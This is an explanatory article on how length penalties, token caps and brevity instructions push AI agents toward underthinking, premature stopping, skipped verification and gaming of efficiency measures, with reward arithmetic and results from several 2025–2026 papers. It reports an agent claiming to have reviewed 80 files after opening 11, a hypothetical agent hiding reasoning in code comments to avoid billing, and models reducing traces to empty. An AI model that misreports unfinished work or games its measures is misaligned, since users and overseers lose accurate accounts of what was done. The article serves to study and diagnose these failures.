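# How efficiency pressure makes AI agents fail: underthinking, premature stopping and skipped verification

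## What efficiency pressure is and which failures it is blamed for

Efficiency pressure is anything that rewards an AI model for using fewer tokens, steps, tool calls or seconds, or forces it to. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers bill by the token.) Developers apply the pressure during training and through product settings. Users apply it when they cap a budget or ask for a short answer. Both have good reason to, because an AI system can use millions of tokens on a single programming job, and some of that work is redundant. But the pressure can cut work that the job needed, and people blame it for failures in which a model does too little and sometimes claims to have done more. It is far less clear than the complaints suggest how often the pressure causes these failures and how often they would have happened anyway.

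Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described one such failure to the magazine Fortune. According to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files, flag the issues in each one and fix what it could. Claude Code said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

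This story is weak evidence because it is one user's experience, relayed by Russell and then by a reporter. The article gives no model version, settings or record of the run, so the cause is unknown. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, offered Nolan a general theory of "lazy" models, in which human graders favoured long answers, models learned to write at length, bills rose, and developers then pushed in the opposite direction until some models quietly did less than users had asked. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, also points to training that discourages heavy computation, but he classes the behaviour as reward hacking (scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage), which can happen without efficiency pressure. Neither was explaining what happened with the 80 files. At least one developer has accepted part of the blame. Anthropic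 traced complaints about Claude Code in April 2026 partly to an attempt to make the model more concise.

### Why long runs cost money and time

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning from checked results. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one (or runs tests on the code), and training makes the kind of text that led to a pass more likely. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on whether the result is correct, so the length of the text doesn't affect it.

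An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading and editing files or running commands. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and instructions and decides when a run ends. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes the loop in a coding agent. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the conversation and the model picks its next action, until the model judges the task complete. Every call sends the accumulated conversation through the model again.

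Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each call adds 2,000 more. Because every call resends the whole conversation, the model processes 1.96 million input tokens over 40 calls, although the conversation never holds more than 88,000. Over 20 calls, the total is 580,000. Halving the number of calls cuts the input by 70%, which is why anyone paying for it would like agents to make fewer calls.

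Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect with eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round code reasoning task and 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed and that they have cached. At the GPT-5 prices the paper lists, a million tokens cost $1.25 as fresh input, $0.125 as cached input and $10 as output. But in the paper's close study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, there were so many cached tokens that they were the largest cost in every phase of the work. Time also adds up, because a model generates its output one token at a time and then has to wait for its tools.

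### Overthinking, the reason for the pressure

The case for cutting tokens rests on their cost and on evidence that many of them do nothing useful. Spending reasoning or steps that do not improve the result is called overthinking. The evidence for it goes back to a 2024 paper by Chen, Xu and colleagues. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* found that early reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer when asked for the sum of 2 and 3. One response, from QwQ-32B-Preview, contained 13 solutions in 901 tokens, and the first, 39 tokens long, was already correct. Across three sets of maths problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer.

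Later models still do this. In an example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before producing a correct 12-line function of 103 tokens.

Chen and colleagues' main efficiency measure counts everything after the first correct answer as waste. Applying it requires knowing which answer is correct, and that information isn't available to the model when it either continues or stops. One of the 13 solutions to 2+3 checks the sum by subtraction, which is unnecessary for 2+3 but useful on a problem where the first answer might be wrong. Continuing can also do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes computation, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it.

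The best current figures on how much of an agent's output can be cut come from Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*. They had a language model read records of agent runs and mark text that could be removed without losing useful work, and it marked roughly 18% of output tokens. They then cut passages from the reasoning of the model Kimi-K3 while it worked and made it choose its action from what was left. On SWE-bench Verified, cutting restatements and padding removed 41% of the reasoning and barely changed the success rate (89.0% before, 89.5% after), while cutting all the reasoning lowered it to 73.0%. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 62.3% when 46% of the reasoning was cut, and to 56.0% when all of it was cut.

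I think this is good evidence that much reasoning can be removed, but rather weak support for removing it by counting tokens. In the pruning experiment, a second model read each passage before anything was removed. A simple length penalty or token cap counts every token equally, whether it belongs to a restated plan or a necessary check.

### Where the pressure enters

Efficiency pressure can be a term in the training reward, as in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026). An answer loses no reward for its length until it enters a buffer zone before a fixed maximum, and the penalty then grows in proportion to how far into the zone it runs. For correct answers, the penalty is weaker on problems the model seldom solves, so that the model has room for longer answers to hard problems. An answer that reaches the maximum unfinished always gets the full penalty.

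Efficiency pressure can come as a hard limit on tokens, steps or time, which ends the run even if the work is unfinished. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran 150 attempts at difficult SWE-bench tasks. Six timed out, all at the two higher effort levels they tried, where the setting made the agent do more work and so hit the time limit. One of the six ended with an empty patch, meaning no changes to the code.

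An effort level is a product setting that controls how much a model reasons and works before it answers. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at None, Low, High and Max. Lowering the setting from Max to High saved 0.80 million tokens with no measurable loss in success rate, but lowering it further to Low cut the success rate from 78.4% to 69.7%.

The last form of efficiency pressure is a direct instruction to be brief or quick. Weinberger and Hozez tested an instruction to work efficiently, open further files only when the evidence requires it, make the smallest sufficient change, run the relevant tests and "stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass".

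The effect of a reward term is the hardest to test. A user can raise a time limit, change an effort level or delete a sentence from a prompt and rerun the job the same day, but to see what a reward term did, someone has to train a second model without it.

### Four failures, in one small task

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) defines underthinking as leaving a promising line of reasoning before following it through. This is different from reasoning too briefly, and the traces can be very long. The models in the paper used 225% more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones because they kept switching between ideas. They were under no known efficiency pressure, so that pressure may not explain every case of underthinking.

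Premature stopping means ending a task, usually with a claim of completion, while required work remains. Skipped verification means leaving out a check of work already done, such as running the tests or rereading a file. Gaming the efficiency measure is a form of reward hacking in which the agent lowers its count of tokens or steps without reducing the resources it actually uses.

In one task from Weinberger and Hozez's experiments, a shop's code has a function that should return the price after a discount but returns the discount itself, so 20% off 100 gives 20 instead of 80. The example here adds an invented complication. The checkout code subtracts the function's result from the price, so its total is right today only because of the bug. The user asks the agent to fix the function and whatever depends on it.

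| Failure | What the record of the run would show |
|---|---|
| Underthinking | The trace asks what else calls the function, drops the question after a sentence, and wanders off to rounding and negative percentages. The agent fixes only the function, and the checkout now charges 20 for an item that should cost 80. |
| Premature stopping | The agent lists the function and the checkout as two jobs, edits the function, and reports both as done. The record contains no edit to the checkout. |
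| Skipped verification | The agent edits both files and reports success. No test command follows the last edit. The patch may well be right. |
| Gaming the measure | The developer charges for tokens in the reasoning trace. The trace is two lines long, and the agent works the problem out in a long comment inside the code, where the charge does not apply. |

A run can show several of these failures at once. If the story about the 80 files is accurate, that agent both stopped prematurely and made a false report.

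Skipped verification needs the most care, because a run can skip a check and still be correct. A missing check matters when something has changed since the last one. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, labels skipped verification from the order of events: no recognised validation, a final edit after the last test, or a repair that the agent never verified. Checking accounts for 26.4% of the fresh input tokens in those runs, so it is an obvious thing to cut, and some of it is useless. Weinberger and Hozez found that the runs with the most redundant re-checking cost about 18 times as much as clean runs at the median and succeeded no more often. In one of them, the agent reran a test suite six times after it had already passed.

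As for gaming, a model can shift work from tokens that are counted to tokens that aren't, even when training doesn't reward the shift. With reasoning switched off, Kimi-K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its visible replies and tool calls as it did at Low effort on two of Zeng and colleagues' benchmarks. A developer who counted only reasoning tokens would have recorded a drop to zero and missed this increase.

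### How to tell whether the pressure was the cause

Checking whether short runs fail more often than long ones doesn't show whether stopping early causes failure, because difficulty affects both length and success. Hard problems take more tokens and also fail more often, so short runs can look better than long ones even if cutting any given run short would make it fail. Bai and colleagues partly control for difficulty by comparing four runs of the same agent on the same problem. They found that accuracy rose a little from the shortest run to the next and then levelled off. Their comparison still doesn't show whether a run was long because the agent had got lost.

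Running the same model on the same tasks with and without the efficiency pressure, and measuring correctness as well as resource use, would settle whether the pressure causes the failure. For the 80 files, this would mean giving the same version of Claude Code the same files many times, with and without a suspected brevity setting, and counting how many it opened. If it opened 11 either way, the setting was not the cause.

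Weinberger and Hozez, who work at the company PointFive, come close to this design. They varied the wording of the request over 24 small coding tasks and scored the results with hidden tests, which the agent never sees, so passing its own tests was not enough. On clearly specified tasks, the instruction to work efficiently did not measurably reduce diagnosis or final checking. On a task with an ambiguous specification, 3 of 5 runs with the instruction failed the hidden tests, against 0 of 5 without it. The agent had not opened a requirements file in the repository. Five runs per condition is very few (if three of the ten were going to fail anyway, all three would fall in the same condition one time in six), but the unopened file makes it believable that the instruction caused the failures.

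Their effort experiment shows why one model's result does not carry over to another. On 25 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort and 19 at high effort, while Claude Opus 5 solved 17 and 18. Chance also plays a large part. When the experimenters reran ten tasks whose outcome had differed between effort levels, six were solved at both levels.

Anyone running the comparison should check that the pressure took effect, because Weinberger and Hozez found that changing the effort setting on one provider's service did not reliably change how much seven open-weight models wrote. They should also measure cost in money per solved task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

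## Putting a price on length in the training reward

A developer who puts length into the training reward has to decide how many tokens a correct answer is worth. In the two simplest formulas, the developer sets this with a single number. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length of the output in tokens, including the reasoning trace.

- All-answers price: R = correct − λL
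- Correct-only price: R = correct × (1 − γL)

With λ at 0.00003, every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.03, as much as a three-percentage-point drop in the chance of being right. The correct-only penalty applies the same reduction to right answers, but a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its length.

### When a check is worth its tokens

Suppose a model answers one kind of problem in 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. If it also checks its answer, it writes 2,800 tokens in total and is right 94% of the time.

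If the length penalty applies to all answers, the average reward is 0.90 − 2,000λ without the check and 0.94 − 2,800λ with it. The check adds 0.04 and subtracts 800λ, so it raises the average reward only if λ is below 0.00005. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the averages are 0.90 × (1 − 2,000γ) and 0.94 × (1 − 2,800γ). The check then adds 0.04 and subtracts 832γ, so it raises the average reward only if γ is below about 0.000048.

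| Price | Coefficient | Average reward without the check | With the check | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.00003 | 0.840 | 0.856 | Checking |
| All answers | 0.00007 | 0.760 | 0.744 | Skipping |
| Correct only | 0.00003 | 0.846 | 0.861 | Checking |
| Correct only | 0.00007 | 0.774 | 0.756 | Skipping |

With a penalty of 0.00007 per token, the model gets more reward by skipping a check that would have made it right more often. The developer, probably without meaning to, has made saving 800 tokens worth more than four points of accuracy, so the model isn't exploiting a loophole when it skips the check.

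When the length penalty applies to all answers, the threshold is the gain in success divided by the extra tokens. A developer can estimate both before training by running the model with and without the check. The threshold falls as models improve. A check that raises success from 99% to 99.5% using the same 800 tokens survives training only if λ is below 0.00000625, so a penalty that was harmless for an older model can train a better one to skip useful checks.

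The two formulas differ most on hard problems. With λ at 0.00003, the formula that penalizes all answers subtracts 0.30 for a 10,000-token attempt, so a model with less than a 30% chance of success does best to give a short wrong answer immediately. Under the formula that penalizes only correct answers, even a 5% chance makes the attempt worthwhile, because failed attempts aren't penalized, but this holds only while γL is below 1. With γ at 0.00003, a correct answer longer than about 33,000 tokens gets a negative reward, which is less than a wrong answer gets.

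### Why a tiny price can still press hard

These thresholds assume that training uses the reward directly, but one of the most widely used methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not. In GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

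Take four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their mean length is 2,500 and the standard deviation of their lengths is 1,118. Since all four are correct, their rewards differ only by γ times the difference in length. The shortest answer's reward is therefore 1,500γ above the mean, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 1,118γ. Dividing one by the other cancels γ and leaves +1.34. The other three get +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when γ is so small that the rewards hardly differ at all.)

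Without a length penalty, all four answers would have had the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the group. Even a very small penalty produces a full-strength training signal, all of it about length. In a group of two right and two wrong answers with no length penalty, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. That gap of 2 is smaller than the gap of 2.68 between the shortest and longest correct answers in the first group.

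The table below adds two groups. One is mixed, with correct answers of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and wrong answers of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The other has four wrong answers. Both coefficients are 0.00003, and the table lists the advantages in the same order as the lengths.

| Group | All-answers price | Correct-only price | Correct-only price, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct: 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.045, +0.015, −0.015, −0.045 |
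| Correct: 2,000, 4,000. Wrong: 1,000, 5,000 | +1.06, +0.94, −0.88, −1.11 | +1.06, +0.93, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.485, +0.425, −0.455, −0.455 |
| Four wrong: 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the mixed group, correctness matters much more than length. Under the correct-only length penalty, two correct answers 2,000 tokens apart differ by only 0.13 in that group, but by 1.79 in a group where every answer is correct. The pressure to shorten answers is about fourteen times as strong on the problem the model finds easy.

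The last row shows the best argument against penalizing length in all answers. When the model fails every time, the shortest failure gets +1.34 however small λ is, so training teaches the model to fail quickly on problems it has not yet learned to solve. Penalizing length only in correct answers gives no signal in this case.

The division also invalidates the thresholds for the check. Suppose the groups have eight answers, a common size, and the model is right about 92% of the time. About half of the groups then contain no wrong answer. If lengths in those groups have a standard deviation of 1,118 tokens, as above, the check's 800 tokens lower an answer's advantage by 0.72, or about 0.37 averaged over all groups. A single wrong answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, and the check prevents a wrong answer 4% of the time, so preventing errors raises the average advantage by only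 about 0.1. Training therefore favors skipping the check at any positive γ, including values far below 0.000048, unless lengths already vary much more for other reasons (a standard deviation of roughly 4,000 tokens would be enough).

If the developer drops the division, the coefficient works as intended and the check's threshold is valid again. In the last column of the table, the penalty for 2,000 tokens is 0.06 in both the group of four correct answers and the mixed group, and halving γ halves the pressure. But the division also helps the model learn from rare successes. With it, a single correct answer in a group of eight gets +2.65, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets +1. Without it, the two figures are 0.875 and 0.5, so the rare success gets less extra weight.

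### What the repairs buy and what they cost

Three experiments compare ways of shortening answers on easier and harder problems. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition maths problems. They tried no length penalty, a linear penalty, and a length signal kept separate from the correctness signal. *Apriel-Reasoner* compared a fixed penalty with one that weakens on hard problems, in a 15-billion-parameter model trained on maths, code, puzzles, instructions and function calls. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, used no length penalty and shortened answers only while accuracy held up.

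GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and AIME is a math competition for strong school students. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell lists the comparison model first and the model trained with the repair or length penalty second.

| Design and model | Comparison | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear price, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | No price | GSM8K: 85.1% → 76.1%, 1,921 → 421 tokens | AIME 2025: 25.0% → 23.3%, 11,202 → 10,160 tokens |
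| Linear price, DeepScaleR 1.5B | No price | GSM8K: 87.2% → 77.2%, 1,424 → 224 tokens | AIME 2025: 30.8% → 27.5%, 7,994 → 6,437 tokens |
| Separate length signal, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | No price | GSM8K: 85.1% → 85.0%, 1,921 → 1,211 tokens | AIME 2025: 25.0% → 26.5%, 11,202 → 9,616 tokens |
| Separate length signal, DeepScaleR 1.5B | No price | GSM8K: 87.2% → 86.9%, 1,424 → 672 tokens | AIME 2025: 30.8% → 29.8%, 7,994 → 6,109 tokens |
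| Weaker price on hard problems, Apriel 15B | Fixed price | MMLU-Pro: 75.6% → 77.3%, 1,500 → 1,900 tokens | AIME 2025: 71.7% → 78.3%, 11,100 → 11,300 tokens |
| Constrained training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model | GSM8K: 84.4% → 84.6%, 1,869 → 1,172 tokens | AIME 2024: 30.4% → 28.5%, 14,044 → 12,674 tokens |

The linear length penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest problems. In Peng and colleagues' own results, it removed about 80% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by nine or ten points, compared with two or three points on AIME. They nonetheless argue that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems and too strong on hard ones. The pattern was the same when Wu and colleagues reproduced another method, ShorterBetter, for comparison. GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.4% to 71.2% as answers shrank from 1,869 tokens to 294, while AIME 2024 accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

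The group-relative calculation predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove that the division is responsible, because Peng and colleagues changed the training method as well as the penalty. They used GRPO with the linear length penalty. Without the penalty, they used a method that compares each answer's reward with the mean of the others and does not divide. The training also included no grade-school problems. The models learned to be brief on competition problems and then were brief on easier ones too, so a developer who tests only on the kind of problem used in training could miss the damage.

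#### Separating the length signal

Peng and colleagues also blame the way wrong answers enter the group mean. With p for the share of correct answers and M for their mean length, their equation for a correct answer's undivided advantage rearranges to:

(1 − p)(1 − γM) − γ(L − M)

The last term already compares the answer with other correct answers, as it should. The problem is in the first term, which multiplies the credit for being correct by 1 − γM. When γ is 0.00003 and correct answers average 12,000 tokens, this removes 36% of that credit.

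Their fix computes a separate advantage for correctness and compares lengths only among correct answers. It turns each length into a score between 0 and 1, then multiplies the resulting length advantage by the share of correct answers and by a coefficient β. The score depends on a standard deviation, but β can't cancel because it is applied afterwards.

When they removed parts of this design from the 1.5B DeepSeek model, reducing the length pressure on hard problems proved to matter most. Without this reduction, AIME accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, the same as before training, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of mid-level competition problems, stayed at about 86%. Including wrong answers in the length comparison again had a smaller effect on AIME accuracy, which fell to 25.4%. It also made answers on both sets longer, even though Peng and colleagues had argued that wrong answers make the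 penalty too heavy.

Differences of a point or two here call for caution. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and when Peng and colleagues varied β, accuracy on it ranged from 23.1% to 24.9%, always below their headline figure.

#### Charging less on hard problems

*Apriel-Reasoner* is a cleaner test of the same idea, because its two versions differ only in the length penalty. The penalty applies to the last 2,000 of 16,000 tokens, and for a correct answer it is multiplied by the share of the group's answers that were correct. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens is halfway through that range, so it loses 0.5 if all eight answers in the group are correct, but 0.06 if it is the only correct one.

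The weaker penalty raised accuracy on all four test sets while using between 2% and about 28% more tokens. On the six AIME problems that the fixed-penalty model found hardest, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%, and correct answers grew from about 21,800 tokens to 23,300. On the 19 easiest, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, and correct answers became 6% shorter. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the weaker penalty, because the problems were sorted by the fixed-penalty model's results. Some of its worst results will have been bad luck, which any second model would appear to improve on.

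Reducing the length penalty on harder problems does little to protect the check in the earlier example. The model solves that problem 90% of the time, so the penalty stays at nine-tenths of its full strength on average, even though the check would prevent four wrong answers in every hundred. The measure of difficulty is also rough. In groups of eight attempts, a problem with a 90% success rate looks perfectly easy 43% of the time because all eight attempts succeed.

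#### Leaving a free zone

Apriel-Reasoner applies no length penalty to the first 14,000 tokens. Such an allowance protects both checks and waste that fit within it, and one large enough for hard problems covers nearly everything the model writes on easy ones. The penalty can also be abrupt at the limit. If seven correct answers stay within the allowance and an eighth exceeds it, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth a score of −2.65, whether it runs over by a few tokens or by 2,000.

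Even so, Apriel-Reasoner's answers on MMLU-Pro fell from 3,500 tokens to 1,900 over training, far below the length at which the penalty begins. The length penalty may have had indirect effects, or the model may have become more concise by learning to solve problems within a hard limit. We can't tell which without a training run that had no length penalty.

In this case, the model checked its work more even as its answers got shorter. When GPT-5.4 sorted the model's reasoning steps on AIME, verification rose from 5.3% of steps before training to 8.1% after it, and unproductive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. The number of steps stayed about the same, but each was roughly 35% shorter on correct answers. Again, this compares the model before and after all of its training, so it can't isolate the effect of the length penalty.

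A developer who uses a free zone must still decide how to score wrong answers. One option is to reverse the length penalty for them, so that a long failure scores better than a short one. This removes the reward for giving up, and penalties for exiting early have the same aim. But in a group of wrong answers, the longest then gets the highest advantage, which can teach the model to pad its output on problems it can't solve. By contrast, any penalty on length can lead a model to merge its steps or leave out the reasoning altogether.

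#### Using a constraint instead of a price

Wu and colleagues avoid having to set how much accuracy a saved token is worth. At each training step, they run the current model and a frozen copy of the starting model on the same problems. If the current model's accuracy has fallen too far below the frozen copy's, the update improves accuracy; otherwise, it shortens the answers. Once the answers stop getting shorter, a second stage improves accuracy while holding their length roughly constant. The method requires generating a second set of answers from the frozen model.

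This worked well on GSM8K and on MATH500, where accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.1% with 23% fewer tokens. But the constraint covers only average accuracy on the training problems, and it didn't prevent the loss on AIME. When Wu and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, average test accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.0% while length fell by 45%. Average accuracy also doesn't show losses on individual problems. Among the GSM8K problems on which the 1.5B model's answers became shorter, accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%.

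If the constraint protects only a model's starting accuracy, the model may still miss gains it would have made from training without length pressure. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, training without that pressure raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.9 points. Wu and colleagues have no such run for comparison, so the size of any missed gain is unknown.

#### Adding the pressure later

When length pressure is introduced may also matter. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained models with a reward for correct answers plus a bonus when the model's uncertainty about its next token dropped during reasoning. They added length pressure only in a second phase. Average accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 62.6% when both rewards applied from the start.

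Their explanation is that early length pressure removes uncertain, exploratory text before the model has learned to use it. This fits the measurements, in which the two rewards pushed the model's weights in partly opposite directions before training (a cosine of −0.45, where −1 is directly opposite) but barely conflicted after the first phase (−0.05). This is evidence about one particular bonus, though, and a developer who trains only for correctness might benefit less from delaying length pressure.

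The second phase scores each answer's length against the group mean and gives no bonus for a short wrong answer. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does. For the four correct answers in the earlier example, the advantages would be +1.32, +0.50, −0.50 and −1.32, almost the same as before, regardless of the coefficient the developer chose for length.

### Pricing tool calls

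A developer can also penalize an agent's tool calls in the training reward, and many of those calls look unnecessary. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of research-like questions that require tools. In 82.8% of the runs, the judge found at least one call that the agent could have omitted or merged with an adjacent call without losing evidence for the answer. It judged 68.0% of all calls to be removable.

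That figure is an upper limit on what an agent could save, because the judge saw the finished run. The judge also found that the most common waste, calls that bring no new information, did the least harm. Repeated calls and unused clues were more strongly linked to wrong answers, and a simple count of calls can't distinguish those problems from useful work.

CARE-PO therefore compares the number of calls with a budget for each task. Before training, a language model takes a successful run, reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence each step needs. The cost of a new run is:

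u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the evidence not found

The reward for a successful run is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(k(1 − u)), where u rises with the number of calls and the amount of missing evidence. The tanh curve levels off at −1 and +1, and k sets how steeply the reward falls as the agent makes more calls. With a budget of five calls and k at 1, an agent that finds all the evidence gets 1.19 if it makes three calls, 1.00 if it makes five and 0.62 if it makes ten. A correct guess without any calls also gets 1.00, because missing all the evidence lowers the reward as much as using the whole budget. A failed run can get some credit for evidence, but never more than a successful one.

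During training, a tag in the prompt tells the model whether calls are expensive (low effort) or cheap (high effort), so a user can choose between the two later. These are the results on GAIA:

| Model | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
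| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

More than half of the reduction in calls came from having fewer runs reach the 20-call limit. Before training, 15.6% of the 9B model's runs reached it, and nearly all of those gave a wrong answer. At low effort, only 1.4% of runs reached the limit.

But the judge classed 21% of the calls that disappeared as necessary. Success on GAIA hardly changed, so either the judge was wrong about some of them or gains elsewhere offset the loss. The 9B model's accuracy did fall on all four sets of simpler questions, most of which need only two steps. On one of them, 2Wiki, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. The 4B and 27B models showed no significant loss at either setting.

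CARE-PO doesn't establish that the length penalty improved accuracy on GAIA. It compares its trained models with models that had none of this training, and it includes no run that kept the training but removed the penalty. The reward for success could therefore have produced the whole gain.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) did run that comparison in *ToolSciVer*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to decide whether figures and tables support a scientific claim, using tools that read charts, pick out table rows and enlarge parts of an image. A correct answer received the highest reward when it used no more tool calls than any other correct answer in its group. They also trained a version without this efficiency term, with the rest of the reward unchanged.

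With the term, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on the other. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per question, and responses became half as long. If this result holds up, efficiency pressure does not always do harm. But it comes from a single small model, and the test prompt encouraged tool use, which is where restraint is most likely to help. Such a term can raise accuracy when the calls it removes were doing harm, and tools did harm in this setting. Four of the five untrained models that Zhou and colleagues tried were less accurate on the first benchmark when given the tools.

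Zhou and colleagues set the target at the fewest calls in the group, which is risky because that target moves. As soon as one answer succeeds without a tool, every call in that group counts as excess. Their task has two possible answers, so a guess succeeds about half the time. When Ye and colleagues trained models with OTC-PO, an earlier method with the same kind of target, the 4B and 9B models kept using their tools, but the 27B model fell to 0.01 calls per run partway through training.

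A budget fixed before training avoids this shifting target, and CARE-PO's models of all three sizes kept making calls. But to set the budget, the developer needs a successful run for every training task and an answer that a program can grade.

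## Detecting a model that games the efficiency measure

Penalizing length can go wrong in two ways that need different fixes. Sometimes the model responds correctly to a penalty that the developer set too high, as with the skipped 800-token check in the last section. At other times it games the measure by lowering the count without saving anything, or by leaving out work that the grader can't tell is missing.

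To find out which has happened, a developer can save copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and rescore an early and a late one. The new score penalizes every token a provider would bill, instead of whatever the training reward counted. If the late checkpoint still scores higher, the model responded to the efficiency penalty as intended, and any harm is a reason to lower the penalty. If the training reward rose but the new score didn't, the model is gaming the measure. The test needs a sound grader, because a model that skips necessary work and still passes will look efficient.

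### Reasoning that disappears

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, describe an extreme case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ShorterBetter, which treats the length of the shortest correct answer as ideal and penalizes anything longer. Accuracy on MATH500 levelled off within about 200 training steps, but the answers kept getting shorter, and accuracy then started to fall. After 600 steps the model could still shorten them further. Eventually its trace contained only the opening and closing markers.

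They call this hacking, but another of their experiments suggests a simpler cause, a per-token penalty that was far too large. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, about 33 times the 0.00003 in the last section's examples, the model got 64.2% on MATH500 with 598 tokens per answer. A version penalized per paragraph got 92.0% with 1,353 tokens. At 0.001 per token, saving 755 tokens is worth 0.755 of a correct answer, while the drop in accuracy loses only 0.278. The less accurate model therefore scores higher under that penalty without gaming it.

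A missing trace can also be harmless. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,200 GSM8K problems. Correct answers received a bonus that shrank with length, and wrong answers received none. Before training, every reply contained a trace. After training, traces appeared in 26 of 1,319 replies on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on MATH500, and all 30 on AIME 2024. Ling and colleagues were surprised but count this as a success, since the model seems to detect which questions are easy.

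The saving was real because their reward counted the trace and the answer together. Total output on GSM8K fell by 43% in their 1.5B model and 87% in their 7B model. One 54-token sample reply has no trace, but its answer still contains the two sums the problem needs. A trace might have helped on some of the 338 MATH500 problems that the model answered without one. A developer could check by forcing the model to write a trace on those problems and seeing whether accuracy rises.

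Raising the length coefficient further reduced accuracy, and the harm was easy to miss on simple problems. When Ling and colleagues raised it from 8 to 10 for the 7B model, GSM8K answers got only six tokens shorter and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6%. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.9% on MATH500 and from 50.7% to 42.3% on AIME.

### Steps that merge

To prevent empty reasoning traces, Wu, Cao and colleagues developed Step Pruner, which penalizes reasoning steps instead of tokens and counts each paragraph as a step. A correct answer scores 1, minus 0.01 for every paragraph beyond the number in the most compact correct answer to the same problem. A wrong answer loses the same amount for each extra paragraph but gains nothing for having fewer than that number. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, training skips it.

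They trained 7B and 1.5B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 40,000 maths problems, cutting off each output at 8,000 tokens. They also ran ordinary GRPO on the same problems without the step charge. These are the 7B results (GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions):

| Test | Before training | GRPO, no step charge | Step Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6%, 508 tokens | 88.8%, 919 tokens | 89.0%, 344 tokens |
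| MATH500 | 91.8%, 4,053 tokens | 93.0%, 3,009 tokens | 92.0%, 1,353 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.0%, 8,195 tokens | 50.0%, 6,456 tokens | 51.5%, 3,925 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3%, 14,839 tokens | 53.3%, 9,222 tokens | 50.0%, 4,502 tokens |

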